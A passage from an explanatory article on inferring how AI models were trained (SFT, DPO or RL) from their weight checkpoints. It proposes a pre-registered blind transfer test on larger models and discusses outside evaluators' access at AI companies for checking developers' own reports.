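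Rankings are easier to carry over than thresholds. Leverage differed several-fold between the 0.5B and 7B models, although one ranking also reversed. More RL can lower sparsity while a lower learning rate raises it, and there is no formula for combining the two effects. Rerunning SFT and RL from the target's own starting checkpoint would avoid the differences in size and architecture, but for a model with hundreds of billions of weights, even short runs would take a lot of hardware. Rufus-Air's SFT alone used 512 GPUs.

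Frontier systems may also use a different optimizer. Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, adjusts each update to be about the same size in every direction. Stable rank is useful only because RL concentrates its changes in a few directions, and an optimizer that evens them out could remove that pattern. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* leaves the comparison between the two optimizers to future work.

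### A transfer test

Researchers could settle much of this with a blind test on a larger model. They would choose the measurements, test text, number format and cut-offs using only the small families, and publish these choices before looking at the larger model. They would then receive pairs of its checkpoints without stage labels, predict the training method for each pair or answer "undetermined", and compare their predictions with the developer's records.

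One of Shiromani's side experiments shows the risk of choosing a rule after seeing the results. He wanted to predict whether a model would keep its improvement on a benchmark if he extended its weight change by half. His first rule was right for 5 of 8 models. Looking back at the same results, he found that a simple limit on displacement would have been right for 7 of 8. He then registered that limit before running new experiments, where it was right in all 3 usable cases on school mathematics but in only 1 of 5 on harder problems. A cut-off for DPO or RL chosen after the labels are known could fail on new cases in the same way.

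The set of pairs should include some designed to cause mistakes:

- Two checkpoints from within one SFT run, which should never produce a verdict of RL.
- An SFT run with a learning rate typical of RL.
- A stage of on-policy distillation, for which a classifier with only the three usual labels should answer "undetermined".
- The same RL stage in two number formats, which should get the same answer twice.

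The first round of tests could use Tülu 3 at 70B and 405B, which keep the stage order and most of the recipe used at 8B. Counting unchanged weights requires little more than disk space. Computing leverage is more demanding. Shiromani uses 32-bit arithmetic, so at 405B the weights and the weight difference would take up about 3.2 terabytes of GPU memory. The next round could use the stages of a mixture-of-experts model such as Rufus-Air. Success there would justify a test on a frontier system.

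For a frontier system, the records would have to include the exact starting checkpoint of each stage, any merges, the learning rates, and the number formats used in training and storage. If the developer recombined specialists, the records would also have to include the specialists' checkpoints. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own reports of how much computing power they used, with no independent technical way to check those reports. A forensic test scored against an unchecked report would have the same weakness.

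Evaluators who work inside the companies may be the first outsiders able to test whether these results carry over to frontier systems. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. OpenAI announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. Employee-like access might well include training logs and the weights saved after each stage, but an agreed scope might leave them out unless somebody asks for them. The evaluators could register their predictions before opening the logs, and the weights would never have to leave the company. Both companies can redact parts of what evaluators publish, so the public might see only how well the predictions scored.

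Even a perfect score on every stage of one frontier model would be compatible with an error rate of up to 95% on new families. All the stages count as one family, and the earlier calculation gives this limit for one family with no errors.
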